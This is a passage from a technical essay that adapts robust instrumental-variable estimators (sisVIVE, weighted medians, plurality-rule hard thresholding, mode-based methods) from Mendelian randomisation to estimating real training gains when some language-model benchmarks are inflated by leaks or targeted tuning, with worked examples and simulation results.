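| 3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
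| 4 | 0.21 | 1.57 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.43 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 2.42 | 1.28 | 3.83 |

When the valid and invalid instruments are equally strong, sisVIVE's error jumps once five of the ten are invalid, as the majority rule would suggest. When the invalid instruments are stronger, the error jumps at four, even though the other six are valid and the data determine a unique answer. When the valid instruments are stronger, sisVIVE still works with six invalid ones. Kang and colleagues offered some possible reasons for the failure at four and left a closer analysis to later research.

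### Weight instead of count

The reason is easier to see in the benchmark version of the estimator, which can be derived in a few lines. Suppose the observed changes are independent and equally noisy. sisVIVE then chooses τ and the b_j to minimise

½ Σ (d_j − λ_j τ − b_j)² + κ Σ |b_j|

For a fixed τ, let e_j = d_j − λ_j τ be the part of the change on benchmark j that capability does not explain. If |e_j| ≤ κ, the loss is smallest at b_j = 0, where it equals ½e_j². If |e_j| > κ, the loss is smallest at b_j = e_j − κ sign(e_j), where it equals κ|e_j| − ½κ².

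The loss is therefore quadratic for small misfits and linear for large ones. This is the Huber loss, which statisticians have long used to limit the influence of outliers. Applied to benchmarks, sisVIVE is a Huber regression of the observed changes on the loadings, through the origin and with slope τ.

The larger the penalty, the more the inflated benchmarks raise the estimate. In the seven-benchmark example, sisVIVE gives 2.23 when κ is 0.5 and 2.46 when κ is 1. With a penalty so large that every b_j is zero, it becomes ordinary least squares and gives 4.16. The first two estimates are too high even though the data contain no noise and the method correctly picks out benchmarks 6 and 7. This is because the method absorbs all but κ of each large misfit, and the remaining κ still raises τ. Refitting with only the five benchmarks that have b_j = 0 removes this error and gives exactly 2.

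As κ shrinks towards zero, the linear part of the loss takes over, and the estimator minimises

Σ |d_j − λ_j τ| = Σ λ_j |r_j − τ|

when the loadings are positive. This is the sum that Chen and colleagues' method minimises when the loadings are known, so the result is again a median of the implied effects weighted by loading. If some changes are noisier than others, the developer first divides each equation by its standard error σ_j, and the weights become λ_j/σ_j.

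When all inflation is upward, the clean benchmarks must therefore have more than half the total weight. In the main example they have 4.5 of the 6.5 units, so the weighted median is 2. In the earlier example of five benchmarks with loadings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the three clean ones had only 3 of the 7 units, so the weighted median was 0.9 instead of 0.3.

The same arithmetic explains Kang and colleagues' simulations. When the invalid instruments have strength 2 and the valid ones strength 1, four invalid instruments have more total strength than six valid ones (8 against 6), but three have less than seven valid ones (6 against 7). When the valid instruments are twice as strong as the invalid ones, six invalid instruments have less total strength than four valid ones (6 against 8), but seven have more than three valid ones (7 against 6). Windmeijer and colleagues proved more generally that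 if the direct effects all push the ratios in the same direction, sisVIVE cannot reliably identify the invalid instruments once their total strength exceeds that of the valid ones, even in very large samples.

They also simulated such a case, with a true effect of zero and three invalid instruments out of ten, each three times as strong as a valid one. Each invalid instrument had a ratio of 0.33. With 10,000 observations, the estimate from the instruments sisVIVE kept was off by 0.32 on average, so the method had mostly discarded the valid instruments and kept the invalid ones. The plain median was off by 0.03.

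Weighting can still be useful for reducing the influence of imprecise benchmarks. A benchmark with a low loading gives a noisy implied effect, because dividing by a small loading magnifies any error in the score. The plain median gives it as much influence as the most precise benchmark. The weighted median that Bowden and colleagues propose weights each ratio by its inverse variance, λ_j²/σ_j² for benchmark j. In the five-benchmark example, if all the scores are equally noisy, the clean benchmarks get only 3 of the 11 units of weight, and the estimate is again about 0.9.

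Kang and colleagues' review says that this estimator is consistent whenever the majority rule holds, but Bowden and colleagues require valid instruments to supply at least half of the weight. The review *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* describes a majority by weight as a subtly different assumption from a majority by count, and does not find either clearly more plausible in general.

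Bowden and colleagues' results offer some support for both the plain and the weighted median. In one set of simulations, 25 genetic variants each had a 30% chance of being invalid, and the invalid ones were also the stronger ones. The true effect was zero, but with 10,000 participants the weighted median gave a mean estimate of 0.435, slightly worse than the 0.421 from the ordinary weighted average. The plain median produced false positives much less often than the weighted median.

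With real data on HDL cholesterol and heart disease, the result was the opposite. The plain median of the ratios from variants linked to HDL was −0.267, close to the misleading ordinary average of −0.254. The weighted median was −0.069, with a standard error of 0.071, which is compatible with no effect. Perhaps many of the weaker variants were invalid, while the stronger ones acted mostly through HDL.

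Weighting the median by loading can give a leaked benchmark too much influence. If stronger reference models are also more contaminated, the leaked benchmark's fitted loading is too high, so the weighted median counts it more heavily when it should count it less. The plain median avoids this extra weight, but it isn't safe either, because an overestimated loading also distorts the effect implied by that benchmark. A developer can easily compute both medians. If they differ by more than noise would explain, the high-loading and low-loading benchmarks imply different effects of the training change, and the developer should find out why before reporting either number.

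### Noise when all the inflation is upward

So far the clean benchmarks in the examples have agreed exactly. Suppose instead that noise spreads their implied effects to 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, while the two inflated benchmarks still give 8 and 10. The median of the clean values is 2.0. The median of all seven is the fourth lowest, 2.3. The inflated values raise the median by taking the top two places in the list, although their exact sizes don't matter.

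The size of this bias follows from counting places. Let ε be the share of inflated benchmarks, and suppose that they all lie above the clean ones. Half of all the implied effects lie below the median, and all of these are clean. Since clean benchmarks make up a share 1 − ε of the total, the median sits at quantile

0.5 / (1 − ε)

of the clean estimates, instead of at their midpoint. With two inflated benchmarks out of seven, this is the 70th percentile. If the errors in the clean estimates follow a normal distribution, the 70th percentile is 0.52 standard errors above the true effect. (The exact average for five clean estimates is 0.50.) With 40% of the benchmarks inflated, the median sits at the 83rd percentile, 0.97 standard errors too high. As ε approaches one half, the bias grows without limit.

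Windmeijer and colleagues calculated the same bias for ten equally strong instruments by simulating the sorted estimates. Their results, converted here into standard errors of a single valid estimate, are very close to the values the formula gives.

| Invalid instruments, out of ten | Bias from the formula | Bias from their simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
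| 4 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

They point out that errors all in one direction are the worst case for the median. If half of the invalid instruments pushed the ratios up and half down, the median would not move. In genetics, a second function can act in either direction, but contamination and direct optimisation mostly raise scores, so a developer should expect something close to the worst case.

In simulations by Bowden and colleagues, the weighted median's bias depended heavily on the direction of the direct effects. In the setting where strength was unrelated to the direct effects, 30% of the variants were invalid on average and the true effect was again zero. The weighted median averaged 0.001 when the direct effects were as likely to be negative as positive, and 0.139 when they were all positive. The latter was still far better than the ordinary weighted average, which gave 0.384, but the weighted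 median's 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 22% of the simulated studies instead of the intended 5%.

The bias can be large compared with a typical gain. Suppose a model scores about 60% on each of seven tests of 500 questions, with equal loadings, and a training change truly adds 4 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores on a test then has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If two of the benchmarks are heavily inflated, the median gain will be about 5.5 points on average, or about 4.5 with 5,000 questions per test. In practice both models answer the same questions, and comparing their answers question by question usually gives a smaller standard error.

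Adding more benchmarks of the same length reduces the random scatter of the median, but it does not reduce the bias if the inflated share stays the same. A developer with seventy short benchmarks, twenty of them inflated, would get a precise estimate that was still too high by about half the standard error of a single benchmark.

A developer who knew that exactly two of the seven benchmarks were inflated, and by a large amount, could take the third-lowest implied effect instead of the fourth, because it is the median of the five clean ones. But the developer doesn't know how many were inflated, and if all seven were clean, the third-lowest would be about a third of a standard error too low.

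Another remedy uses the median only as a starting point. Windmeijer and colleagues first use it to estimate each instrument's direct effect. They then run the Lasso again with a lighter penalty on the direct effects that look large and a heavier one on those that look small, a method called the adaptive Lasso. Finally, they estimate the causal effect by two-stage least squares, treating as valid only the instruments whose direct effects the Lasso set to zero. Because the starting point is the plain median, the procedure needs more than half of the instruments to be valid, however strong or weak the invalid ones are.

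In their simulations with three equally strong invalid instruments out of ten, 10,000 observations and a true effect of zero, the average errors were:

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Naive two-stage least squares | 0.300 |
| sisVIVE | 0.048 |
| Median | 0.028 |
| Adaptive Lasso, then two-stage least squares | 0.001 |
| Oracle two-stage least squares | 0.001 |

A simple version of this for benchmarks would be to take the median, set aside every benchmark whose change is further from λ_j times the median than noise can explain, and re-estimate τ from the rest by least squares. Measuring the distance from the median rather than the average is important. Bowden and colleagues tried a weighted median that gave less weight to ratios far from the ordinary weighted average. With 20,000 participants and 30% of the variants invalid in the same direction, this raised the average error from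 0.115 to 0.177. The invalid variants had already shifted the weighted average towards their own ratios, so the method often kept them and discarded valid ones.

The adaptive procedure also works well only when the inflation is large compared with the noise. When Windmeijer and colleagues reduced the sample to 500 and made the invalid instruments three times as strong, the same version of the procedure was off by 0.243 on average, against 0.113 for the plain median. The invalid ratios in that setting were above the truth by only about 1.5 times the standard error of a valid estimate, too close for the procedure to separate them reliably. A developer with short tests and moderate inflation faces a similar problem, and may do better to report the plain median with a warning that it is probably somewhat too high. Neither the median nor sisVIVE comes with a standard confidence interval, so the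 developer has to use other methods to estimate how far the median is from the truth.

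## The plurality rule and the largest agreeing group

Suppose the training change inflates four of the seven benchmarks instead of two. The true effect is still 2, but the implied effects are now 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12. The majority rule fails. The median is 4, twice the true effect, but only 2 appears more than once. The plurality rule lets a developer use the agreement among the clean benchmarks. It requires them to outnumber every group of inflated benchmarks that agree on another value, so three clean benchmarks out of seven can be enough.

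Guo and colleagues proposed the plurality rule and credit the majority rule to Han and to Kang and colleagues. Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017) independently arrived at the plurality rule in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization via the zero modal pleiotropy assumption*. The zero modal pleiotropy assumption is that the most common bias among the ratio estimates is zero.

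### The formal rule

For instrumental variables, the plurality rule states that

number of j with π_j = 0 > number of j with π_j/γ_j = c, for every c ≠ 0

For benchmarks, b_j/λ_j takes the place of π_j/γ_j, so all benchmarks whose ratio equals the same nonzero c give the same wrong estimate, τ + c.

The majority rule implies the plurality rule. If more than half of the benchmarks are clean, the inflated ones form a smaller group even if they all agree with one another. The reverse does not hold, as the example with three clean benchmarks shows.

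The plurality rule gives a unique answer. Suppose two analysts accept the rule, but one believes the true effect is 2 and the other believes it is 6. They must then disagree about which value more benchmarks agree on, and they can settle that by counting the benchmarks that agree on each.

Guo and colleagues proved that the rule is necessary as well as sufficient, unless the researcher knows more about the direct effects. Suppose the implied effects are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 9. Three benchmarks agree on 2 and three on 5, so the rule does not identify the true effect. Choosing 2 because direct optimisation usually inflates scores would add an assumption about the direction of the errors.

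### Inflation that differs in size

The plurality rule suits cases where a developer has optimised for several benchmarks separately. Training on practice problems written for one benchmark and leaked answers to another is unlikely to inflate both scores by the same amount. In Singh's experiment, the effect varied threefold even among leaks planted in the same way.

Two benchmarks inflated by the same amount still imply different effects if their loadings differ. Suppose the true effect is 2 and leaks add 3 units to each of two benchmarks, one with a loading of 1 and the other with a loading of 1.5. The implied effects are then 5 and 4. They would match only if b_j/λ_j were the same for both benchmarks, which would be a coincidence unless the inflation had a common cause. *Valid Causal Inference with (Some) Invalid Instruments* (Hartford, Sridhar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point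 about instrumental variables, that valid instruments are alike but each invalid one is invalid in its own way.

### Two-stage hard thresholding

Guo and colleagues' procedure looks for the largest group by a kind of vote.

1. **Keep the strong instruments.** The analyst drops any instrument whose estimated effect on the exposure is too close to zero, given its standard error. A developer would drop benchmarks with very uncertain loadings. Their implied effects have such large errors that they would appear to agree with almost everything.
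2. **Compare every pair.** The analyst takes each remaining instrument j in turn and supposes that its ratio is the true effect. Every other instrument k then needs a certain direct effect to explain its data. For benchmarks, this is d_k − r_j λ_k. If it is zero to within error, k receives a vote from j.
3. **Count the votes.** The analyst keeps every instrument with votes from more than half of the others and itself, and also those with the most votes.
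4. **Estimate the effect from the instruments kept**, by two-stage least squares. For equally noisy benchmarks with known loadings, this gives Σ λ_j d_j / Σ λ_j², summed over the benchmarks kept.

"Hard thresholding" means the strict cut-offs in the first two steps. If the scores are precise, the three clean benchmarks in the example get three votes each, including their own, and the others get one each, so the estimate is 2.

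When two groups tie, the procedure still produces an estimate. With implied effects of 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 9, six benchmarks have three votes each, the highest count, so the procedure keeps all six. If their loadings are equal, the estimate is 3.5, which matches none of the implied effects. A developer should therefore check the votes as well as the estimate.

Unlike the median, the procedure gives a confidence interval. When the plurality rule holds and there is enough data, this interval is as narrow as it would be if the analyst knew which instruments were valid. This guarantee depends on the procedure selecting the right set of instruments.

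Guo and colleagues tested the method on a case much like the benchmark example, with seven instruments, three of them valid, and a true effect of 1. Without noise, the ratios in the setting with the weakest instruments would have been 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2. The table shows the median absolute error over 500 simulations. The second column, calculated here from their set-up, shows how many standard errors of a single valid estimate fit in the gap of 0.5 between neighbouring groups.

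| Observations | Gap between groups | Hard thresholding | Adaptive Lasso | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The adaptive Lasso starts from the median of the seven ratios, which is 1.5, so its error grows toward 0.5 with more data. Hard thresholding eventually matches the oracle, but with 1,000 observations or fewer it does no better than the adaptive Lasso. The 95% confidence interval from hard thresholding contained the true effect in only 17% of the simulations with 500 observations, and in 90% with 5,000.

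The method can also help when the majority rule holds. With 2,000 observations and ten instruments, three of which were invalid and had positive direct effects, the typical error was 0.07 for the median and 0.03 for hard thresholding, which discards the inflated ratios.

Guo and colleagues also applied the procedure to real data, estimating the effect of schooling on earnings among 3,772 Wisconsin high school graduates. The five instruments included the number of siblings and whether the graduate had grown up near a college. Two-stage least squares with all five estimated that each year of schooling raised log earnings by 0.169, while hard thresholding estimated 0.062. Guo and colleagues prefer the lower figure because earlier studies had found effects between 0.06 and 0.13. This is weak support, because an ordinary regression that ignores unmeasured confounding gave 0.097, also in that range.

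### Noisy scores and few benchmarks

The simulation suggests that groups must be far apart before the procedure can separate them reliably. On the 500-question tests described earlier, a gain has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, so a gap of 7.1 standard errors is 22 points. With 5,000 questions per test, the same gap is about 7 points.

The developer in the earlier example saw seven scores rise by 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 11 and 18 points. In the version of the vote that Kang and colleagues give in their review, with seven instruments and a 5% significance level, two estimates agree if they differ by less than about 2.7 standard errors of their difference, which is about 12 points for tests of 500 questions. The gain of 11 therefore agrees with all the others and gets seven votes, counting its own. Each gain of 4 gets six, and the gain of 18 gets two. The procedure keeps every benchmark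 except the one that gained 18 and estimates a gain of 5.2 points, even though five of the seven benchmarks are clean and the median is 4. With 5,000 questions per test, estimates agree only if they are within about 4 points of each other, and the procedure gives 4.

Moderate inflation does the most harm here. Hartwig and colleagues note that an invalid instrument whose ratio is close to the true effect is more likely to contaminate the main group, but introduces little bias when it does. A badly inflated benchmark is easy to spot and exclude. The gain of 11 is large enough to distort the estimate but small enough to be mistaken for noise on a short test.

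Inflated benchmarks can also agree by chance, especially when there are few benchmarks. Suppose three of seven benchmarks are clean, and the implied effects of the other four fall at random across some range away from the clean group. If the scores are too noisy to separate values closer than a fifth of that range, there is a 31% chance that at least three of the four will appear to agree, enough to tie with or outnumber the clean group. Halving the noise lowers the chance to 10%, but takes about four times as many questions.

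Adding benchmarks also helps, provided that the inflation on each is unrelated to the inflation on the others. With 30 clean benchmarks and 40 inflated ones, the plurality rule could fail only if at least 30 of the inflated ones landed close together by chance, which would almost never happen. The median would still be biased upward.

### Other ways to find the largest group

Hartwig and colleagues place a small bell curve over each ratio estimate, add the curves together, and take the location of the highest peak as their estimate. This avoids having to decide which instruments agree. The width of the bell curves is called the bandwidth. Wide curves merge neighbouring groups, and narrow ones make the estimate less precise. For the implied effects 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, their default bandwidth puts the peak at about 2.6, because 4 and 6 pull it upwards. Halving the bandwidth moves the peak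 to about 2.1.

How many invalid instruments this estimator can tolerate depends on how they group. If there are eight instruments, two valid ones are enough when the other six all give different ratios, but not when three of the six agree. Hartwig and colleagues compared the method with the weighted median in simulations with 30 genetic variants, a true effect of zero and direct effects that all raised the outcome. These are the average estimates:

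| Invalid variants | Weighted median | Mode-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.076 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.168 | 0.040 |
| 60% | 0.305 | 0.129 |
| 70% | 0.433 | 0.294 |
| 80% | 0.541 | 0.501 |

The plurality rule held in every row because the direct effects were all different, but the mode-based estimate was still badly biased once most of the variants were invalid. It was also less precise than the weighted median. In simulations with only valid variants, a true effect of 0.1 and 25,000 people in each of the two samples, its standard error was three times as large, and it detected the effect 59% of the time, compared with 95% for the weighted median.

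Windmeijer, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *The confidence interval method for selecting valid instrumental variables*, draw an interval around each ratio and select the largest group in which all the intervals overlap. They start with wide intervals and narrow them until the group passes the Sargan test, which checks whether its ratios differ by more than noise would explain. In finite-sample simulations with a design close to that of Guo and colleagues, the interval method performed better overall than hard thresholding. When they applied both methods to 96 genetic variants for body mass index, with diastolic blood pressure as the outcome, hard thresholding rejected too few variants, and the sets it kept failed the Sargan test.

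The requirement to pass a test does not remove the problem of noise. For the seven gains on 500-question tests, at the 5% level, the confidence interval method would also keep the gain of 11 and give an estimate of 5.2. The choice of method can still matter. In the earlier UK Biobank comparison, hard thresholding gave an estimate in the lower cluster and the confidence interval method gave one in the upper cluster.

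These procedures save computing time when there are many instruments, but seven benchmarks form only 120 subsets of two or more. A developer can test every subset for agreement and see whether another agreeing group is nearly as large as the largest.

ModeIV, a method from Hartford and colleagues, requires the analyst to specify a minimum number of valid instruments, V. It finds the narrowest interval that contains V of the estimates and averages the estimates inside. Suppose noise changes the seven implied effects to 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 4, 6, 6.1 and 12. With V set to 3, the answer is 2.0, but with V set to 2, the narrowest interval runs from 6 to 6.1 and the answer is 6.05. Hartford and colleagues found that setting V to half the number of instruments tended to work well in their simulations.

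Hartford and colleagues designed ModeIV for effects that can be non-linear and can differ between groups of people. In a simulated genetic study with 100 instruments, half of them valid, its error was 0.037. The same underlying estimator had an error of 0.035 when given only the valid instruments and 0.099 when it treated all of them as valid. But a plain average of the 100 separate estimates had an error of 0.041, so this was not a severe test. In another simulation, invalid instruments agreed by chance in several places. The researchers recommend using ModeIV only when most of the instruments are valid, unless the analyst has an independent reason to trust the most common estimate.

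Other methods use more information than the size of each group. Burgess, Zuber and colleagues (*Modal-based estimation via heterogeneity-penalized weighting*, 2018) average over all subsets of the instruments, giving more weight to large subsets and less to those whose members disagree. Xu and Li (*Leveraging Local Distributions in Mendelian Randomization*, 2024) look for the sharpest peak instead of the highest. In their example, only 350 of 2,000 variants are valid. The invalid ones form a higher peak at the wrong value, but it is broader because their direct effects vary. Valid estimates differ only through noise, so their peak is as narrow as the standard errors predict. Seven benchmarks are too few to judge the shape of a peak, but a developer with many more could use this idea.

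### Testing the rules against the scores

A developer can turn the earlier check for one agreeing group of more than half the benchmarks into a formal test that can falsify the majority rule. For each of many candidate values of τ, the developer counts the benchmarks whose observed change is within a margin of error of λ_j τ. If no count exceeds half the benchmarks, the test rejects the majority rule. With seven benchmarks, known loadings and a margin of 2.7 standard errors, the test would wrongly reject a true majority less than 5% of the time.

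If the implied effects are precisely estimated at 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, at most three of the seven benchmarks agree, so the majority rule fails. But if the estimates were 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, four benchmarks would agree on 8, and the test would pass even if the true effect were 2 and a shared leak had inflated all four.

Noise can also hide a violation. Suppose the values 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 were gains in percentage points on 500-question benchmarks. Each gain would have a margin of about 8 points on either side, so all seven would be compatible with a true gain of 5. The test would find no violation, although only three of the benchmarks were clean.

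The plurality rule is harder to refute, because almost any list of implied effects has a largest group. Only a tie contradicts it, and noisy scores can rarely establish an exact tie. Xu and Li point out that data cannot verify either rule. A developer can still compare the median with the value from the largest group. Under the majority rule, both should be close to τ, apart from noise and the median's upward bias, so a gap larger than these would explain is a reason to doubt that most of the benchmarks are clean.

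## Real gains that differ from one benchmark to another

So far, every clean benchmark has implied the same effect. The estimators assume this, and they also assume that the training change affects a single capability.

Suppose a developer adds a reinforcement learning stage for programming that raises coding ability by 6 units and leaves general knowledge unchanged. The developer tests the model on three coding benchmarks and four knowledge benchmarks, all with loadings of 1. No test items leaked, and nobody tuned the model for any of the seven benchmarks. The implied effect is 6 on each coding benchmark and 0 on each knowledge benchmark.

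The median is 0. The largest agreeing group also gives 0, so hard thresholding keeps the four knowledge benchmarks and treats the whole gain on each coding benchmark as inflation. A developer who trusted either estimator would conclude that a successful training stage had achieved nothing. The checks described earlier do not detect the error, because more than half of the benchmarks agree and the median matches the largest group's value.

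If the developer swaps one knowledge benchmark for a fourth coding benchmark, both estimates jump from 0 to 6, and the training change appears to have harmed performance on the three remaining knowledge benchmarks. The plain average moves only from 2.6 to 3.4, but it describes neither ability. The training change affects coding and knowledge differently, so no single number can describe both effects.

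### One capability or several

A single capability can produce unequal gains, because benchmarks have different loadings on it. But if a single capability explains the gains, the ratio between them must be the same for every training change. If one change raises the log-odds on a mathematics test three times as much as on a knowledge test, every other change must do the same.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against constant proportions in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which analyses about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. Post-training, which is everything a developer does after the first long stage of training on general text (pre-training), gave the largest gains on tests of hard mathematics and following instructions. Gains were much smaller on the other four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which relies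 heavily on knowledge. Models with only pre-training already scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them in mathematics.

The advantage of larger models also differed between benchmarks. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could reach about 94% on the mathematics test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models still scored higher. These comparisons are observational, and some of the gain in mathematics may come from developers targeting the test.

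The same researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores on which models differ most. Three components accounted for about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks. Only the first rose clearly with the amount of computing used in pre-training. The best values reached on the other two barely changed as computing increased.

A single scale may therefore describe the effect of more pre-training well but the effect of a specialised training stage badly. The single-scale model of Ho and colleagues can fit a large collection of models for the same reason. If the models differ mainly in how much compute they were trained with, most of their scores will rise together, and the fit will provide little information about the effect of a change aimed at one skill.

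Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, argue that model ability has many dimensions. They used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each question requires. They then estimated the abilities of 15 models on the same scales. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on quantitative and logical reasoning and, less predictably, on understanding other minds. Ratings on different scales were only moderately correlated across questions. Many benchmarks required abilities other than those their designers meant to test, so a real coding benchmark is unlikely to measure coding ability alone.

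The best evidence for a single scale comes from *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same additional training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Without this training, the models ranked differently even on benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. After it, the rankings largely agreed, and the table of scores became what they call essentially rank one. In a rank-one table, each score is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark, like capability and loading in the equation for d_j.

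Some of the apparent variety in models' abilities therefore comes from unequal preparation for particular tests. However, this result concerns what models can achieve after extra training. If that training teaches the comparison model much of what the other model learned in its programming stage, the measured coding gain will shrink, even though customers using the two models as released would notice a large difference.

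### Estimating several effects at once

A developer who accepts that there are two capabilities can estimate two effects. With coding and knowledge, the equation becomes

d_j = λ_j1 τ_1 + λ_j2 τ_2 + b_j

where τ_1 is the effect on coding, τ_2 is the effect on knowledge, and each benchmark has a loading on both. One clean benchmark no longer determines the answer. Suppose a benchmark with loadings of 1 on coding and 0.5 on knowledge rises by 6.5. The true effects could be 6 and 1, or 5 and 3, or any other point on a straight line. A second benchmark with loadings of 0.5 and 1 that rises by 4 gives another line, and the two lines cross only at 6 and 1.

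The equation lets a surplus of one ability make up for a shortage of another. In an illustration by Zhou and colleagues, however, a model fails a question because one ability is too low, no matter how strong the others are. Adding the two effects is therefore an approximation, and probably a better one for small training changes than for large ones.

When real gains differ from one benchmark to another, a developer can use the estimator of Liang and colleagues described earlier. It takes the median over each benchmark's pairs with the others, then the median of those medians. With seven benchmarks, each belongs to six pairs. If five benchmarks are clean, each clean benchmark is paired with another clean one in four of its six pairs, so its median is correct. Five of the seven medians are then correct, so the final median is correct too.

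For k capabilities and p benchmarks, the number of clean benchmarks must exceed

(p + k − 1) / 2

The number of clean benchmarks needed grows with the number of capabilities, k, so 30 benchmarks and 18 capabilities would require 24 clean benchmarks. Liang and colleagues used the estimator as the starting point for an adaptive Lasso in simulations with two exposures and 21 instruments, nine of them invalid. With 2,000 observations and a standard way of setting the penalty, the adaptive Lasso selected exactly the right instruments in 99% of runs.

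The formula assumes that any k benchmarks can determine all k effects. This assumption fails for two pure coding benchmarks, because neither measures knowledge. When each instrument affects only one of two exposures, Liang and colleagues pair instruments across the two groups and require most instruments in each group to be valid. For benchmarks with known loadings, this amounts to taking a separate median for each subject. In the opening example, it correctly gives 6 for coding and 0 for knowledge.

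The separate medians tolerate one inflated benchmark among the three coding tests and one among the four knowledge tests, but not two inflated coding tests, even if the other five benchmarks are clean. This is a serious weakness because a developer who trains a model on programming problems is more likely to inflate two coding scores than one score in each subject.

### Votes for a line instead of a point

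*Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (Mei, Fan and Guo, 2026) extends the plurality rule to several effects. The combinations of effects that would explain an instrument's data without a direct effect form a line when there are two effects and a plane when there are three. The generalised plurality rule requires the true combination to lie on more of these lines or planes than any false one.

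A majority of clean benchmarks does not guarantee this. In the following invented example, three of the five benchmarks are clean, and the true effects are 6 on coding and 1 on knowledge.

| Benchmark | Coding loading | Knowledge loading | Observed change | Inflation | Fits (6, 1) | Fits (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | Yes | No |
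| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 | No | Yes |

The true and false combinations each get three votes. Benchmark 1 is clean, but it counts towards both because it does not measure knowledge. If there were only one capability, a clean benchmark could never support a wrong answer.

Mei and colleagues show that such ties are rare when the errors are unrelated. If the loadings and the direct effects are independent draws from continuous distributions, no false combination of two effects gets more than two votes, so three valid instruments are enough. Benchmarks do not fit these assumptions well, because some measure almost only one subject, which puts their loadings on the other close to zero, and one batch of training data may inflate several scores together.

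For cases where the loadings are not random, they give a condition that guarantees the rule. Let h₀ be the smallest number such that any h₀ clean benchmarks are enough to determine all the effects. The number of clean benchmarks must exceed

(p + h₀ − 1) / 2

If any two clean benchmarks determine both effects, h₀ is 2, and the condition matches that of Liang and colleagues. With four clean knowledge benchmarks and three coding benchmarks, h₀ is 5, because the four knowledge benchmarks do not measure the effect on coding. The condition then requires six of the seven benchmarks to be clean.

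Without the stricter requirement, the combination of effects that fits the most benchmarks can be wrong even when five of the seven benchmarks are clean. Suppose practice problems inflate two of the three coding benchmarks, so that both imply an effect of 10 on coding instead of 6. The true combination, 6 on coding and 0 on knowledge, fits the clean coding benchmark and the four knowledge benchmarks, five in total. The false combination, 10 and 0, fits six, because it matches both inflated coding benchmarks and the same four knowledge benchmarks.

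Small violations can also make confidence intervals miss the true effect too often. Mei and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with two exposures and seven instruments. Five instruments were valid, the sixth had a direct effect of 0.5, and the seventh had a direct effect that varied from 0 to 0.5 across simulations. The 95% confidence interval from hard thresholding contained the true effect about 95% of the time when the seventh instrument's direct effect was zero or above 0.4. When that direct effect was between 0.05 and 0.3, the interval contained the true effect much less often, because the procedure often classified the seventh instrument as valid.

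To address this, they add random noise to the estimated direct effects many times, select a set of instruments after each draw, and combine the confidence intervals from every set that is large enough. In their simulations, accepting only sets that satisfied the majority condition gave much shorter intervals than accepting the largest set in each draw, and the shorter intervals still contained the true effect as often as intended. If almost no draw produces a large enough set, the majority condition may be false.

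Applying this to benchmarks requires the developer to choose the capabilities beforehand and know every benchmark's loading on each one. If the model omits a third ability, a real gain in it will look like inflation, as coding did in the opening example.

### Treating the differences as random

Researchers who test people can also model the variation between questions without deciding which questions to trust. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues did this in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024), using pooled data from 24 randomised trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. They analysed 5,313 patients who had a rating after six weeks. Clinicians had rated each patient on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale, which cover symptoms such as low mood, guilt and insomnia.

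Like Halpin and Gilbert's model of school tests, theirs adds an effect specific to each item to the treatment's effect on the underlying trait, which here is the severity of depression. In the notation used for benchmarks, the effect that item j implies is

r_j = τ + ζ_j

where ζ_j comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The model estimates the spread of that distribution together with τ, the average effect.

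The drugs reduced symptoms by an average of 0.20 log-odds. The effects on individual items had a standard deviation of 0.18, almost as large as the average. Allowing for this variation nearly doubled the standard error of the average, from 0.027 to 0.052, which is equivalent to losing three-quarters of the patients. The larger figure includes the uncertainty about which symptoms were on the scale. For a similar new item, the 95% prediction interval ran from a reduction of 0.58 to an increase of 0.17, so the drugs might make some other symptom slightly worse.

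Six of the 17 items form a shorter scale of core symptoms, including low mood and guilt, and whether an item belonged to that scale explained half of the variance between items. The effect was a reduction of about 0.38 on these six and 0.11 on the other eleven. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a trial using only the short scale would make the same drugs look more effective. They doubt that anyone chose the six items to make these drugs look better, because the short scale is older than the drugs. Age is less reassuring for a benchmark, because an old public test has had more time to leak.

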